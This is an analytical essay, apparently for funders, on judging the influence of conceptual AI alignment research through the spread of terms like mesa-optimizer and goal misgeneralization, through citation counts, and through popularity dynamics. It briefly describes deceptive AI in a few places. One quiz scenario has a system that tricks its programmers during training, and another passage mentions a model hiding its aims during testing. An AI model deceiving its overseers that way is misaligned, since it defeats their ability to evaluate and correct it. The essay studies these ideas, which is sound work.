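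In *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell call natural latents a major foothold but say their main focus is now finding the next one. They still lack an account of how minds represent abstractions, which the 2023 critique also asked for. One commenter, who had not followed the recent work in detail, thought natural latents were not much progress. The 2026 posts that link to *The Plan* have at most 50 karma each.

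Machine learning researchers, however, were still studying whether different systems learn the same concepts. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks trained on different data and tasks converge on a shared model of reality. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) builds on that proposal and looks for mathematical reasons why such convergence would happen. Someone counting links on LessWrong in 2026 would have thought the subject was fading. If machine learning researchers find strong convergence, that will support a central claim of Wentworth's hypothesis, whether or not his theorems helped them.

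## What does it mean when a new term catches on?

People can build on an idea by using its name without linking to it, and link counts miss this kind of uptake. Someone who writes that a model has an "inner alignment" problem is relying on a distinction from a 2019 paper, even if they have never opened it.

Conceptual researchers coin terms routinely, because much of their work consists of separating things that people had treated as one. Once two kinds of failure have different names, someone can claim that a remedy works for one and not the other, and other people can check. A field that adopts such a term has probably gained something. But people may also adopt a term because it is short or fashionable, and then know no more than they did before. Three questions help a funder tell the difference:

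- Do different people apply the term to the same cases?
- Does it support a claim that could turn out to be false?
- Would anything be lost if everyone went back to ordinary words?

### Mesa-optimizers and inner alignment

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. Training a neural network is a search through possible settings of the network. If training produces a network that runs its own search, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one its programmers used in training.

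In this scheme, outer alignment means making the training objective match what the programmers want, and inner alignment means making the mesa-optimizer's objective match the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, and no one can tell which from its behaviour until it enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

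By 2021 a newsletter for alignment researchers was describing mesa-optimization and inner alignment as important topics. People were already using "inner alignment" inconsistently. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, reported a lot of confusion and proposed new definitions that limited inner alignment to mesa-optimizers. Hubinger called the broader problem, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong objective, a failure of "objective robustness".

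One reviewer still found the definitions confusing and wanted a simple mathematical model to make them precise. The reviewer imagined an AI researcher who means well but unwittingly builds a dangerous system. Hubinger's scheme implies that someone with good objectives can cause a catastrophe only if they lack "capability robustness", but the reviewer couldn't see in what sense this researcher lacked it.

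Other writers used "inner misalignment" in broader senses. Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* includes a version that sorts failures by their main cause. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares a system's behaviour with the objective its designers used.

| Source | What counts as inner misalignment |
|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | A mesa-optimizer's objective differs from the training objective |
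| *Outer vs inner misalignment* | A system misbehaves mainly because of how it generalises from training, and not because the training rewards were wrong |
| Shah and colleagues | A system's behaviour fits a different objective from the one its designers used to build it |

Only the first definition requires anyone to know what happens inside the system.

Around 2022, one researcher gave more than ten full-time alignment researchers a short quiz. In the first scenario, programmers reward an AI system for useful changes to their code and judge every change correctly during training. After deployment, the system builds farms where people must spend all day approving useless changes. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment. The second scenario was the same, except that the system had noticed it was in training and had written useful code only to trick the programmers. Almost everyone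 called this inner misalignment.

The second scenario only adds a detail to the first, so anyone who was sure the second showed inner misalignment should have called the first either inner misalignment or ambiguous. The quiz was small and informal, and people changed their minds quickly after discussion. One reader also defended the majority's answers, arguing that the first scenario was ambiguous but more likely an outer failure. Even so, these were some of the people who knew the term best, and their first answers were inconsistent. The researcher who set the quiz advised against classifying failures as inner or outer at all.

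### Turner's objection

In 2022 Alex Turner, whose work on power-seeking the LTFF had funded, criticised the division between inner and outer alignment. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarises the strategy he opposed. Developers write a loss function, the formula that scores a model during training, so that it captures very precisely what they want. They then use it to train the AI to care only about optimizing that objective. Turner argued that each step includes an unnecessary difficulty or assumption.

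Turner compared a loss function to a chisel, which can shape a statue without looking like one. Similarly, a dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may give it a treat for lifting its front paws. An AI system that cared only about its score would have a reason to look for plans that fool the scoring method, so its developers would need one that nothing could fool. Turner instead wanted systems that care about the intended result itself.

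Turner's other argument was based on human values. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't trying to maximise the reward signals in his own brain, even though those signals helped shape his values. In Turner's view, the only known human-compatible values arose through what would count as inner alignment failures in the 2019 vocabulary.

Hubinger had already conceded part of this, writing that the terminology's biggest mistake was to presume developers should find an aligned loss function and then train a model to optimize it. He privately gave Turner a looser definition of outer alignment, which Turner disagreed with less. Commenters were more divided. One accepted the chisel comparison but thought it meant developers had even less control over the result, which would make alignment harder. Another thought it was easy to dismiss the search for better loss functions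 without proposing a design that didn't need them. Turner pointed to his essay on training an AI to make diamonds, but the commenter thought this design also needed a reliable loss function. A third had only used "outer" and "inner" as a checklist for finding problems, and was surprised that anybody tried to solve the two separately.

The exchange counts in favour of the terms on the second test, because the division supported a definite claim about how to build a safe system and Turner could say which steps he rejected and why. The exchange also shows why the first test matters, because some replies defended a different division from the one he had attacked.

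"Mesa-optimizer" has a clearer meaning than "inner alignment". Whether a network runs an internal search is a question of fact, so the claim that training will produce such networks could be false. But researchers can't tell whether a network runs a search just by watching its behavior, which makes the term hard to apply. The phrase "a trained network that runs its own search for ways to achieve an objective" is clumsy but complete, and would work almost as well. The 2019 paper's larger contribution was probably the questions it raised about such networks, such as when training would produce them and what their objectives would be.

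### The same worry in machine learning papers

Some of the best experimental work on this worry does not use the 2019 paper's best-known word. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

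The agent might have learned to move right, or to reach the wall the coin used to be next to. To find out which, the researchers let it pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, which suggests it had learned to move right.

In the first public version of their paper, Langosco and colleagues called this an "objective robustness failure", using the vocabulary Hubinger had proposed in 2020. They switched to "goal misgeneralization" at Rohin Shah's suggestion, partly so that the field would not have two names for the same thing. They also wanted a term that did not depend on the idea of optimization. An agent can competently pursue the wrong goal without running an internal search, so they noted that their experiments did not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

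Their formal definition has two conditions. The agent must earn little reward in the new environment, and its behaviour τ must on average satisfy

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The left side is the probability of that behaviour if an agent pursuing some reward produced it, averaged over the possible rewards. The right side is the probability if a "device", a fixed rule with no goal, produced it. In a small grid world, this test distinguished an agent that went confidently to the wrong place from one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

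Shah and colleagues extended the idea beyond agents that learn from rewards and added the condition that the system must still be capable of achieving the intended goal. In one example, they showed a language model ten dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables before doing a sum. When they then gave it a sum with no unknowns, 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?"

They could not decide whether another example was goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If it had learned the wrong goal from correct feedback, the term applied. If the people rating its answers would have preferred that answer, the feedback itself was wrong. One of the model's creators guessed that the ratings on such questions had been noisy. Researchers can therefore disagree about how to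 apply this term too, but here they know what information would help settle the disagreement.

The new term does well on the second test, because the CoinRun agent could have gone to the coin, and the experiment would then not have shown the failure. But the experiment shows only that the failure can happen. Shah and colleagues point out that researchers designed many of their examples to produce it, so the examples provide little evidence of how common it is.

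Going back to "the model generalised badly" would also lose the distinction between failing through incompetence and competently pursuing the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which took up the term soon afterwards, gives a practical reason for separating the two. An agent that can better predict the effects of its actions will usually make fewer incompetent mistakes in new situations. But if it has the wrong goal, the same improvement can make things worse, because it will pursue that goal more competently.

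A funder who measured the 2019 paper's influence by searching machine learning papers for "mesa-optimizer" would miss most of this. Langosco and colleagues cite the paper and borrow its term "behavioral objective". They based one of their mazes on an idea of Hubinger's and took another environment from a 2019 Alignment Forum post about mesa-optimizers. This conceptual writing led to experiments that could have come out differently. Such follow-on work is hard to find in the record on natural abstraction.

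The experimenters were not fully independent of the people whose ideas they tested, because Hubinger and Shah advised them. The experimenters met through AI Safety Camp, the programme for newcomers, and one of them also had support from the Long-Term Future Fund.

The 2019 paper doesn't deserve all the credit either. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of the worry back to Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano in 2016. Before 2019, people had also called it, or something close to it, "subsystem reasoning", "optimization daemons" and the "reward-result gap". By 2010, the machine learning literature already included the observation that a limited agent may do better by pursuing a substitute for its real objective, as animals seek food rather than descendants.

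### From simulators to personas

*Janus Simulators*, an article on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, brought janus's September 2022 essay to a wider audience. It explains that earlier theorists had sorted future AI systems into agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions. According to janus, GPT was instead a simulator, and the characters in its text were "simulacra".

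Many later posts linked to the essay, but its readers disagreed about what a simulator was. The reviewer who had called its core thesis wrong took janus to mean that GPT predicts text by internally simulating the process that produced it. A defender replied that this was a common mistake, and that the text so far is the state of the simulated world, while GPT supplies the rule for what comes next. Another defender compared GPT to a weather model that learns patterns from past weather without calculating the physics of the atmosphere.

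A similar disagreement arose in the comments on *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*, an EA Forum post. The post connected janus's framework with the "masked shoggoth", a popular image of a language model as an alien creature hiding behind a friendly mask. A commenter objected that janus had been looking for a word that did not imply anyone was behind the mask.

The reviewer asked what the term "simulator" predicts on the defenders' reading. Almost any program that works step by step would then be a simulator, including AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess. A defender answered that AlphaZero cannot take the first 20 moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and continue in Carlsen's style. That is a difference, but "trained to imitate" describes it just as well. The same defender admitted that the simulator framing was no more accurate than thinking directly about predicting the next word,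 but defended it as a way to compress ideas so that people could think bigger thoughts at once.

Three years later, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, gave a closely related idea a new name and more definite predictions in *The Persona Selection Model*. They wrote that they wanted to "articulate and name the idea", claimed no originality, and credited janus among six earlier sources. In their account, a language model first learns to simulate many characters by predicting text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

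The persona account implies that training a system to give a certain answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it. This fits an odd result from 2025, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began to express a wish to harm people. A programmer who secretly inserts security holes may well be malicious. The broader change disappears if the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, as the persona account would suggest, because someone who does what they were asked has shown no malice.

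These successes are weaker evidence than they look, because the explanation came after the experiments. Marks and colleagues also think that some results that appear to contradict their model can be explained in ways compatible with it, and they admit that it is often hard to say whether a given behaviour supports it. But other researchers can test the model by choosing new training data, predicting the resulting personality and checking whether they were right. "GPT is a simulator" gave them much less basis for such predictions.

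Anthropic's choice of words also bears on the third test. Marks and colleagues write "character" and "persona" where janus wrote "simulacrum", and their argument seems to lose nothing. "Simulacrum" may have helped people form the idea in 2022, but they no longer need the word to express it.

Some later writers have adopted the new name. *LLMs roleplay characters* explains the idea as the persona selection model and recommends janus's essay as further reading. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* examines how three well-known alignment techniques each affect persona selection. Engineers who shape a model's personality use a different term, "character training". RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) says this work happens mainly inside the leading AI companies, with little public research as of mid-2026. Crediting janus with that practice would be a stretch, since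 companies have an obvious commercial reason to care how their products talk.

### Drift, vividness and membership

As more people use a term, its meaning can change until it contradicts the original. In Hubinger's 2020 scheme, inner alignment was one part of objective robustness, and others later renamed failures of objective robustness "goal misgeneralization". An inner alignment failure was therefore a type of goal misgeneralization. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) reverses this and calls goal misgeneralization a type of inner alignment failure.

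Some writers knowingly depart from a term's technical meaning. *Is alignment even falsifiable* notes that inner and outer alignment have precise technical definitions but borrows only the rough intuition behind them. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* attributes much of the confusion to people mixing up several reasonable meanings of the terms, such as kinds of threat or conditions that a safety proposal has to meet.

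Confusion about a term can even make it look more successful. One copy of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* lists 44 incoming links from posts and comments, of which 32 date from 2021 and 2022, five from 2023 and three from 2024. Judging by their titles, at least six of the linking posts are mostly about what alignment terms mean or how to compare versions of them. These figures count links to one post, not uses of the phrase "inner alignment", but counting the phrase would have the same problem, because every argument about its definition repeats it.

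Vagueness may help a term spread. In 1989 Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer described "boundary objects", things that different groups can adapt to their own needs while still recognising them as the same thing. They studied a natural history museum, where amateur collectors and professional biologists cooperated without agreeing on what the specimens were for. "Inner alignment" may have worked similarly, since theorists who cared about internal search and experimenters who cared about behaviour could both use it. Such a term can bring people together, but its popularity is poor evidence that they agree on anything.

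A vivid name has an advantage over an exact one because people can remember it and feel that they understand it before they read a definition. It also brings associations that its author may not want. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to replace "optimization daemons" partly because it made the systems sound human. They also warned readers that a mesa-optimizer is not a little agent living inside a network. The word "simulators" came naturally to janus after many hours of experimenting with GPT, without a conscious choice, and much of the later argument was about what the word suggested. A term can also catch on without being vivid, as the dull phrase "goal misgeneralization" did in technical papers.

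People also use terms to show that they belong to a field. An applicant who writes about mesa-optimizers shows that they have read what other alignment researchers read, so newcomers have a reason to pick up the vocabulary whether or not it helps them think. A funder can check whether an applicant is using the idea by asking them to describe the project without the term. An applicant who is using it should be able to name the system and the objective, and explain how the system might fail to pursue that objective.

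## What do academic citations capture, and what do they miss?

An academic citation names its source, whereas a term can spread without anyone crediting the person who coined it. Databases also count citations, so a funder can look up a researcher's total in a minute. For conceptual alignment research, that total is often misleading because the databases barely cover the places where much of the work appears, and because researchers can cite a work without having checked it.

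### How a count is made

A database such as Google Scholar or Semantic Scholar collects papers, extracts the entries in their reference lists and tries to match each entry to a record of the cited work. A work's citation count is the number of successful matches. The database misses a citation if it never collects the citing paper, has no record of the cited work, or fails to match the entry to that record.

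Citation indexes often have no record of a forum post to match citations to. *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, a post from January 2023, complained that neither site had an easy way to cite a post in a paper, although MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, did. One reader replied that generating a formatted reference would be simple, but much less useful unless Google Scholar also indexed the posts, and the reader didn't know how to arrange that. The essayist Gwern had gotten a personal website indexed by adding a few hidden labels to each page, giving the title, author and date. Gwern also occasionally merges duplicate records by hand, so even an indexed essay's citation count depends partly on how carefully its author maintains the records.

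Even when a paper cites a post, it may name the wrong author. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) cites Richard Ngo's essay on outer and inner misalignment, but its reference list gives the author as "Alignment Forum". A database that used this entry to count citations by author would not credit Ngo.

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases for research on the subject and warned that a considerable amount of interesting work never reached peer-reviewed outlets. At best it appeared as preprints, and otherwise in blogs and their comments. They thought this made people more likely to reinvent each other's ideas. MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work at all.

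Turning a post into a paper takes time too. Joe Carlsmith's report on existential risk from power-seeking AI reached arXiv, where researchers can post papers without waiting for peer review, more than a year after he first published it. Other people then have to write papers that cite it. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) notes that recent AI papers may not have had enough time to collect citations. If a grant lasts a year or less, the first citations of the work it funded could easily arrive after the decision on renewal.

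### One paper, two counts

Citation counts also differ between databases for papers that both cover. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, compared counts for 42,255 papers from AI companies in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Semantic Scholar's counts were about 1.9 times as high on average, with a median of 1.4. The average leaves out papers with no citations in OpenAlex, which probably include some of the largest differences. Cottier and colleagues could not tell which database was more accurate. Semantic Scholar may find more real citations, or it may count false matches and duplicates.

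The gap affects comparisons between researchers because it isn't the same for everyone. OpenAI's papers had 4.2 times as many citations in Semantic Scholar as in OpenAlex, while the ratio was 3.6 for DeepMind's papers and only 1.4 for Xerox's. At those ratios, an OpenAI paper and a Xerox paper with 100 citations each in OpenAlex would have 420 and 140 in Semantic Scholar. A funder should at least take all the counts in a comparison from one database, though this doesn't remove the bias.

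Database errors distort short publication records the most. OpenAlex credited OpenAI with a 2017 reprint of a famous image recognition paper because one of its authors had joined the company after writing the original. The reprint had 18,199 citations. Cottier and colleagues removed it by hand and added 82 OpenAI papers that the search had missed. These corrections raised the company's total from about 13,000 citations to 20,000 but cut its yearly citations per author from 163 to 96. An alignment theorist may have only three or four indexed papers, so one missing or duplicated record can change the total more than any real difference in how people received the work.

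Citation counts also vary with an author's employer. Färber and Tampakis found that AI papers with at least one company author receive significantly more citations than others, and considerably more attention online. Some of these papers may be better, since companies can afford experiments that universities cannot. But an independent theorist lacks a company's computing resources and publicity, which may partly explain a low citation count.

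### Should alignment posts be on arXiv?

In 2022 a forum user argued that many alignment posts could easily go on arXiv. Google Scholar would then list them, and people outside the alignment community would read them and could cite them. A visible citation count would attract more readers, some of whom would also cite the work. The user saw this effect, known as cumulative advantage, as a reason to post on arXiv. It also means that funders have reason to be cautious about citation counts, since part of any later count would come from the decision to use arXiv rather than from the ideas.

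The user thought most posts did not belong there, but named several conceptual works that probably did, including Ngo's introduction to AI safety and Ajeya Cotra's long report on when transformative AI might arrive. One supporter had written evidence summaries for governments and companies and had almost always excluded anything not listed on Google Scholar or in a publication archive, so work that existed only on a forum would rarely have reached those readers.

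Another reader saw little use in arXiv except for status, since anyone searching for a topic in AI safety would find the forum post anyway, and a web page is easier to search than a PDF. Someone who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong went further in a reply to *Publish or perish*, a post about academic publishing. They argued that journals make authors wait for reviewers, who then discuss the work in private, whereas comments under a post arrive quickly and everyone can read them. That is a good argument for doing research on forums, but it doesn't help a funder who wants to know what people outside the forum think.

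People also disagreed about how much work it takes to put a post on arXiv. A mathematician with 28 papers there said that submitting one usually took less than 15 minutes, but writing something that looks like a paper takes far longer. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, suggested that a post probably should not go on arXiv if it took less than 300 hours to create, and warned that moderators expect the format of the main machine learning conferences. David Manheim helped turn a post by Scott Garrabrant into a paper on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it. The conversion took about a hundred hours, and the paper received 7 citations in its first year and 50 more by 2022. Another paper began as a post that took its author perhaps 20 hours to write, and the same person logged 89 hours converting it. The extra explanation, figures and references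 improved the work, but the more scholarly style and the effort spent on margins did not.

Effort did not guarantee acceptance. Neel Nanda submitted an analysis of "grokking", in which a neural network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training examples. The moderators rejected it as a blog post, although one reportedly liked the content. They later rejected a properly typeset version. They also turned down Steven Byrnes's heavily linked series, "Intro to brain-like AGI safety". Byrnes could only guess whether they had objected to the layout, the casual tone or the unusual mixture of subjects, and he posted the series on another archive.

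The rules have become stricter since then. In late 2025 arXiv began requiring review and position papers in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere first. According to The Decoder, arXiv had never officially accepted such papers, but its moderators used to let some through. Ordinary research papers are unaffected, but much conceptual alignment writing argues for a position, and a moderator could reasonably class it as a position paper. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that since January 2026 first-time submitters have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Previously, an email address from a research institution was enough.

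### More papers, more citations

The stricter rules are partly a response to a rise in submissions. According to arXiv's own figures in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), the archive received almost twice as many submissions in September 2026 as two years earlier, and AI tools contributed to the increase. On 1 October, arXiv temporarily limited each submitter to two papers a month while its staff work out what good practice should be.

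Every new paper cites earlier work, so the total number of citations grows too. The last column of the table shows how many citations a paper would receive from one month's submissions if one in a thousand of them cited it.

| Month | Submissions to arXiv | Citations at one per thousand papers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | 10 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 21 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40 |

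The paper is no more prominent in the last row than in the first. The effect is much stronger in some fields. Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. A theorist whose yearly citations doubled over that period may have become less prominent, so citation counts, like karma scores, are hard to compare across years.

AI tools may also have made a citation weaker evidence that the citing author read the source. An author who lets a model draft the background section can cite thirty papers without opening any of them. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in alignment research.

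The cap probably won't do much to restore the old meaning of a count. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. Few conceptual researchers write more than two papers a month, but Avasthi notes that rejected submissions also use up the cap. This gives authors a reason not to submit an essay that moderators might call a blog post.

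### Do sound papers get more citations?

Even if a database counted every reference correctly, a funder would still need to know whether better work is cited more. In 2019 Dag Aksnes, Liv Langfeldt and Paul Wouters reviewed several decades of research on this question. They divided quality into soundness, originality, scientific value and value to society. They concluded that citations reflect some of a work's scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations, and that there is no evidence that citations reflect the other dimensions. Studies that compare citation counts with expert ratings tend to find a positive but far from perfect correlation. That correlation need not come from soundness, since experts also value influence and may know a paper's citation count when they rate it.

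The economists Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy tested soundness more directly in 2021. They used three large projects in which researchers had repeated published experiments: 100 from psychology journals, 18 from economics journals, and 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. About four in ten of the psychology results replicated, as did about six in ten of the others. They then compared the Google Scholar citations of the original papers that replicated with those of the papers that didn't.

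Papers whose results failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those whose results held up. The gap was widest for *Nature* and *Science*, at about 300. The citation gap did not shrink noticeably after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations of the failed results acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to more interesting results. It is less likely that reviewers couldn't recognize weak results, because experts in these fields had predicted fairly well which results would hold up.

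The study covers fewer than 140 experiments, so a handful of very famous papers can move an average a long way. A single failed replication doesn't prove that the original result was false, and people may cite a paper for its method or for another experiment in it. In a much larger study in 2023, Wu Youyou, Yang Yang and Brian Uzzi trained a model to estimate from the text of a psychology paper how likely its results were to replicate, and applied it to more than 14,000 papers. A paper's citations were unrelated to its estimated replicability. These are estimates, not actual replications, but together the two studies give a funder no reason to treat a high citation count as a sign that a result is sound. Conceptual work might be different, since a careful reader can find a gap in an argument without running an experiment, but if careful readers miss the gap, no replication project will expose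 it.

Citations would be better evidence of soundness if alignment researchers regularly checked one another's results and cited the checks. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for such checks in a pilot sample of ten papers on training models with human feedback, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and safety evaluation, interpretability, and robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations.

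With only ten papers, a rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 27.8%. Navaie also coded all the papers alone. A study of at least 30 papers with a second coder is under way. The test was hard to pass, because a paper usually appears before anyone has had a chance to replicate it. The sample also has no category for conceptual work, where an independent check would normally be another person working through the argument. The result is still a useful warning against assuming that the papers behind a citation count contain many independent checks.

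### Who counts as an outsider?

Citations could also help a funder by showing that people with no stake in an idea took it up, but only if the funder knows who is an outsider. Roytburg and Miller offer some evidence on how tightly AI safety researchers are connected. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including most of the leading ones in machine learning. Using keywords and a language model, they selected 6,442 papers on AI safety or on AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems. They then linked coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set, which left 4,564 people.

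Overall, 83.1% of collaborations were within one of the two fields. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the same figure for ethics was 68.2%. The overall figure is higher because each collaboration between the fields lowers both fields' figures but is counted only once in the total. All three figures fit a network with about 100 collaborations within safety and 77 within ethics for every 36 between them. If the same people had chosen partners at random, only about half of collaborations would have been within a field.

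This calculation has no separate category for authors who had published on both subjects, although they make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned them to one side or left them out, and another choice might have produced a less striking number. Some of their other results depend little on the divide between the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields, but when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. The clearest sign of separation is that five steps of co-authorship connect only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

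All of these figures measure co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller chose not to use citations because they consider them a noisy and imperfect signal of how people receive ideas, but they acknowledge that co-authorship misses influence through reading. A safety researcher could cite many ethics papers without ever working with their authors, so the figures don't show that over 80% of a safety paper's citations come from inside the field. The study also left out preprints and forum posts, where most conceptual alignment research appears.

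The study suggests that an unfamiliar name on a citing paper doesn't establish independence. Safety researchers write mostly with one another, so the unfamiliar author may be a collaborator's collaborator who learned the idea from the same mentor. Publication at a general machine learning conference doesn't establish it either, since many of the safety papers in the study appeared at such conferences. A citation from an ethics researcher would be unusual and worth reading closely, but the lack of one should count for little against a theorist, because safety and ethics researchers disagree about which problems matter.

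### Reading the citations

Even with those complications, citations can capture uptake that forum signals miss, because a computer scientist who has never visited LessWrong or the Alignment Forum can still cite a paper.

In 2020, a year after Hubinger and colleagues introduced the mesa-optimizer, Juric and colleagues at the University of Zagreb called it an important concept for long-term research and added that its relevance to current practice had yet to be demonstrated. Their citation shows that the idea spread quickly, but nothing in their own analysis depended on it.

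Navaie cites the same 2019 paper for two purposes. One is the possibility that a model hides its real aims during testing, which Navaie's argument that passing a test is weak evidence of safety depends on. The other is the general need for independent replication, for which the paper appears in a string of references even though it contains little about that subject. A database records a single citation, which doesn't distinguish between these uses.

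To find out whether other researchers rely on an idea, a funder can sort the citing papers the same way as follow-on posts, by asking whether each one by an independent author would have to change if the idea turned out to be wrong. A proof that relies on a definition would have to change, and so would an experiment designed to test a predicted failure. A sentence in the background section usually would not. This check is quick for a theorist with few indexed papers. Adam Gleave could not judge the doctoral research that had earned Adam Shimi six citations, but he could have looked through the six citing papers in an afternoon and learned whether anyone outside Shimi's own group had relied on it.

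## How do popularity, networks and in-group approval raise uptake?

Before anyone can rely on a paper or a post, they have to come across it, decide to read it and judge it worth building on. Factors other than the work's quality can influence each step. People tend to come across what is already popular, read authors they have heard of, and approve of arguments that share their assumptions. These three causes affect all five signals and often act together.

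Popularity, networks and in-group approval can be distinguished by what a website would have to change to remove their effects. Popularity would stop mattering if nobody could see the current count or sort by it, and networks would matter less if nobody could see the author's name. In-group approval would still have an effect until readers from another school of thought also judged the work. A school of thought here is a group of researchers who share assumptions about what the alignment problem is and which work on it is worth doing.

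### Two posts and an urn

The Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, is a simple model of cumulative advantage, the tendency of what is already visible to attract more attention. The urn starts with one black ball and one white ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour.

Now replace the balls with links. Two equally good posts, A and B, start with one link each. If A has a links and B has b, the next link goes to A with probability

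a ÷ (a + b)

The first new link is equally likely to go to A or B. If it goes to A, then A has two of the three links and gets the next one with probability 2/3. The chance that A gets both of the first two new links is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. B has the same chance of getting both, so the chance that they get one each is also 1/3. In general, after n new links, A is equally likely to have gained any number from 0 to n.

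In the long run, A's share of the links is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. Half the time, one post ends up with at least three quarters of the links, and one time in five it gets at least 90%. The first few links matter most, and whichever post gets the first new one finishes ahead three times in four. A funder who saw only the final counts would usually see a clear winner, even though the posts were equally good.

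Derek de Solla Price used much the same rule to model how scientific papers accumulate citations. The rule is plausible for links too, because authors often find posts to link to by following other people's links. But the urn model leaves out judgment, and real readers sometimes stop reading a bad post.

### Eight versions of the same music chart

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied how much luck still matters when people can judge for themselves. They built a website where 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to any of 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free.

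A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so the eight worlds were repeated runs from the same starting point. The researchers measured a song's quality by its downloads among the participants who saw no counts.

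The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people per world each time. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people who saw download counts also saw the songs ranked by those counts, much as LessWrong's front page favours posts with high karma.

The table's figures come from a later analysis of the data, *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012). Inequality is a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs get the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets them all. Unpredictability is the average difference, in percentage points, in a song's share of downloads between two worlds.

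| | Inequality, counts hidden | Inequality, counts shown | Unpredictability, counts hidden | Unpredictability, counts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run, random order | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Second run, ranked list | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1%, so a typical difference of 1.3 points between worlds is large. Salganik and colleagues still found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Songs of middling quality had the least predictable ranks. If posts behave similarly, a funder can learn something from a very large difference in uptake, but little from the order of two posts in the middle.

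Krumme and colleagues reproduced these results with a more elaborate urn model. In their model, a listener first picks a song to try, influenced by its title, its position on the screen and its download count. The listener then decides whether to download it based only on its quality. They concluded that popularity affected which songs people tried, but not whether they liked them.

They also simulated what would happen with 100,000 listens per world instead of about 2,500. The differences between worlds almost disappeared when nobody could see the counts, but about two thirds remained when people could see them. More attention therefore doesn't necessarily correct early luck. The counts did help listeners, though. In the simulation, downloads rose from about 39 to 51 per hundred listens because people tried better songs more often. A popularity ranking can be a good guide to what to try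 next even if it is a poor way to decide which of two songs is better.

This experiment may understate the problem for conceptual research. Listeners can usually tell within a few minutes whether they like a song, but many readers of a technical post can't tell whether its theorem is right or useful. If popularity brings them to the post and they then vote for it out of respect, their votes don't correct for the extra attention it got from being popular.

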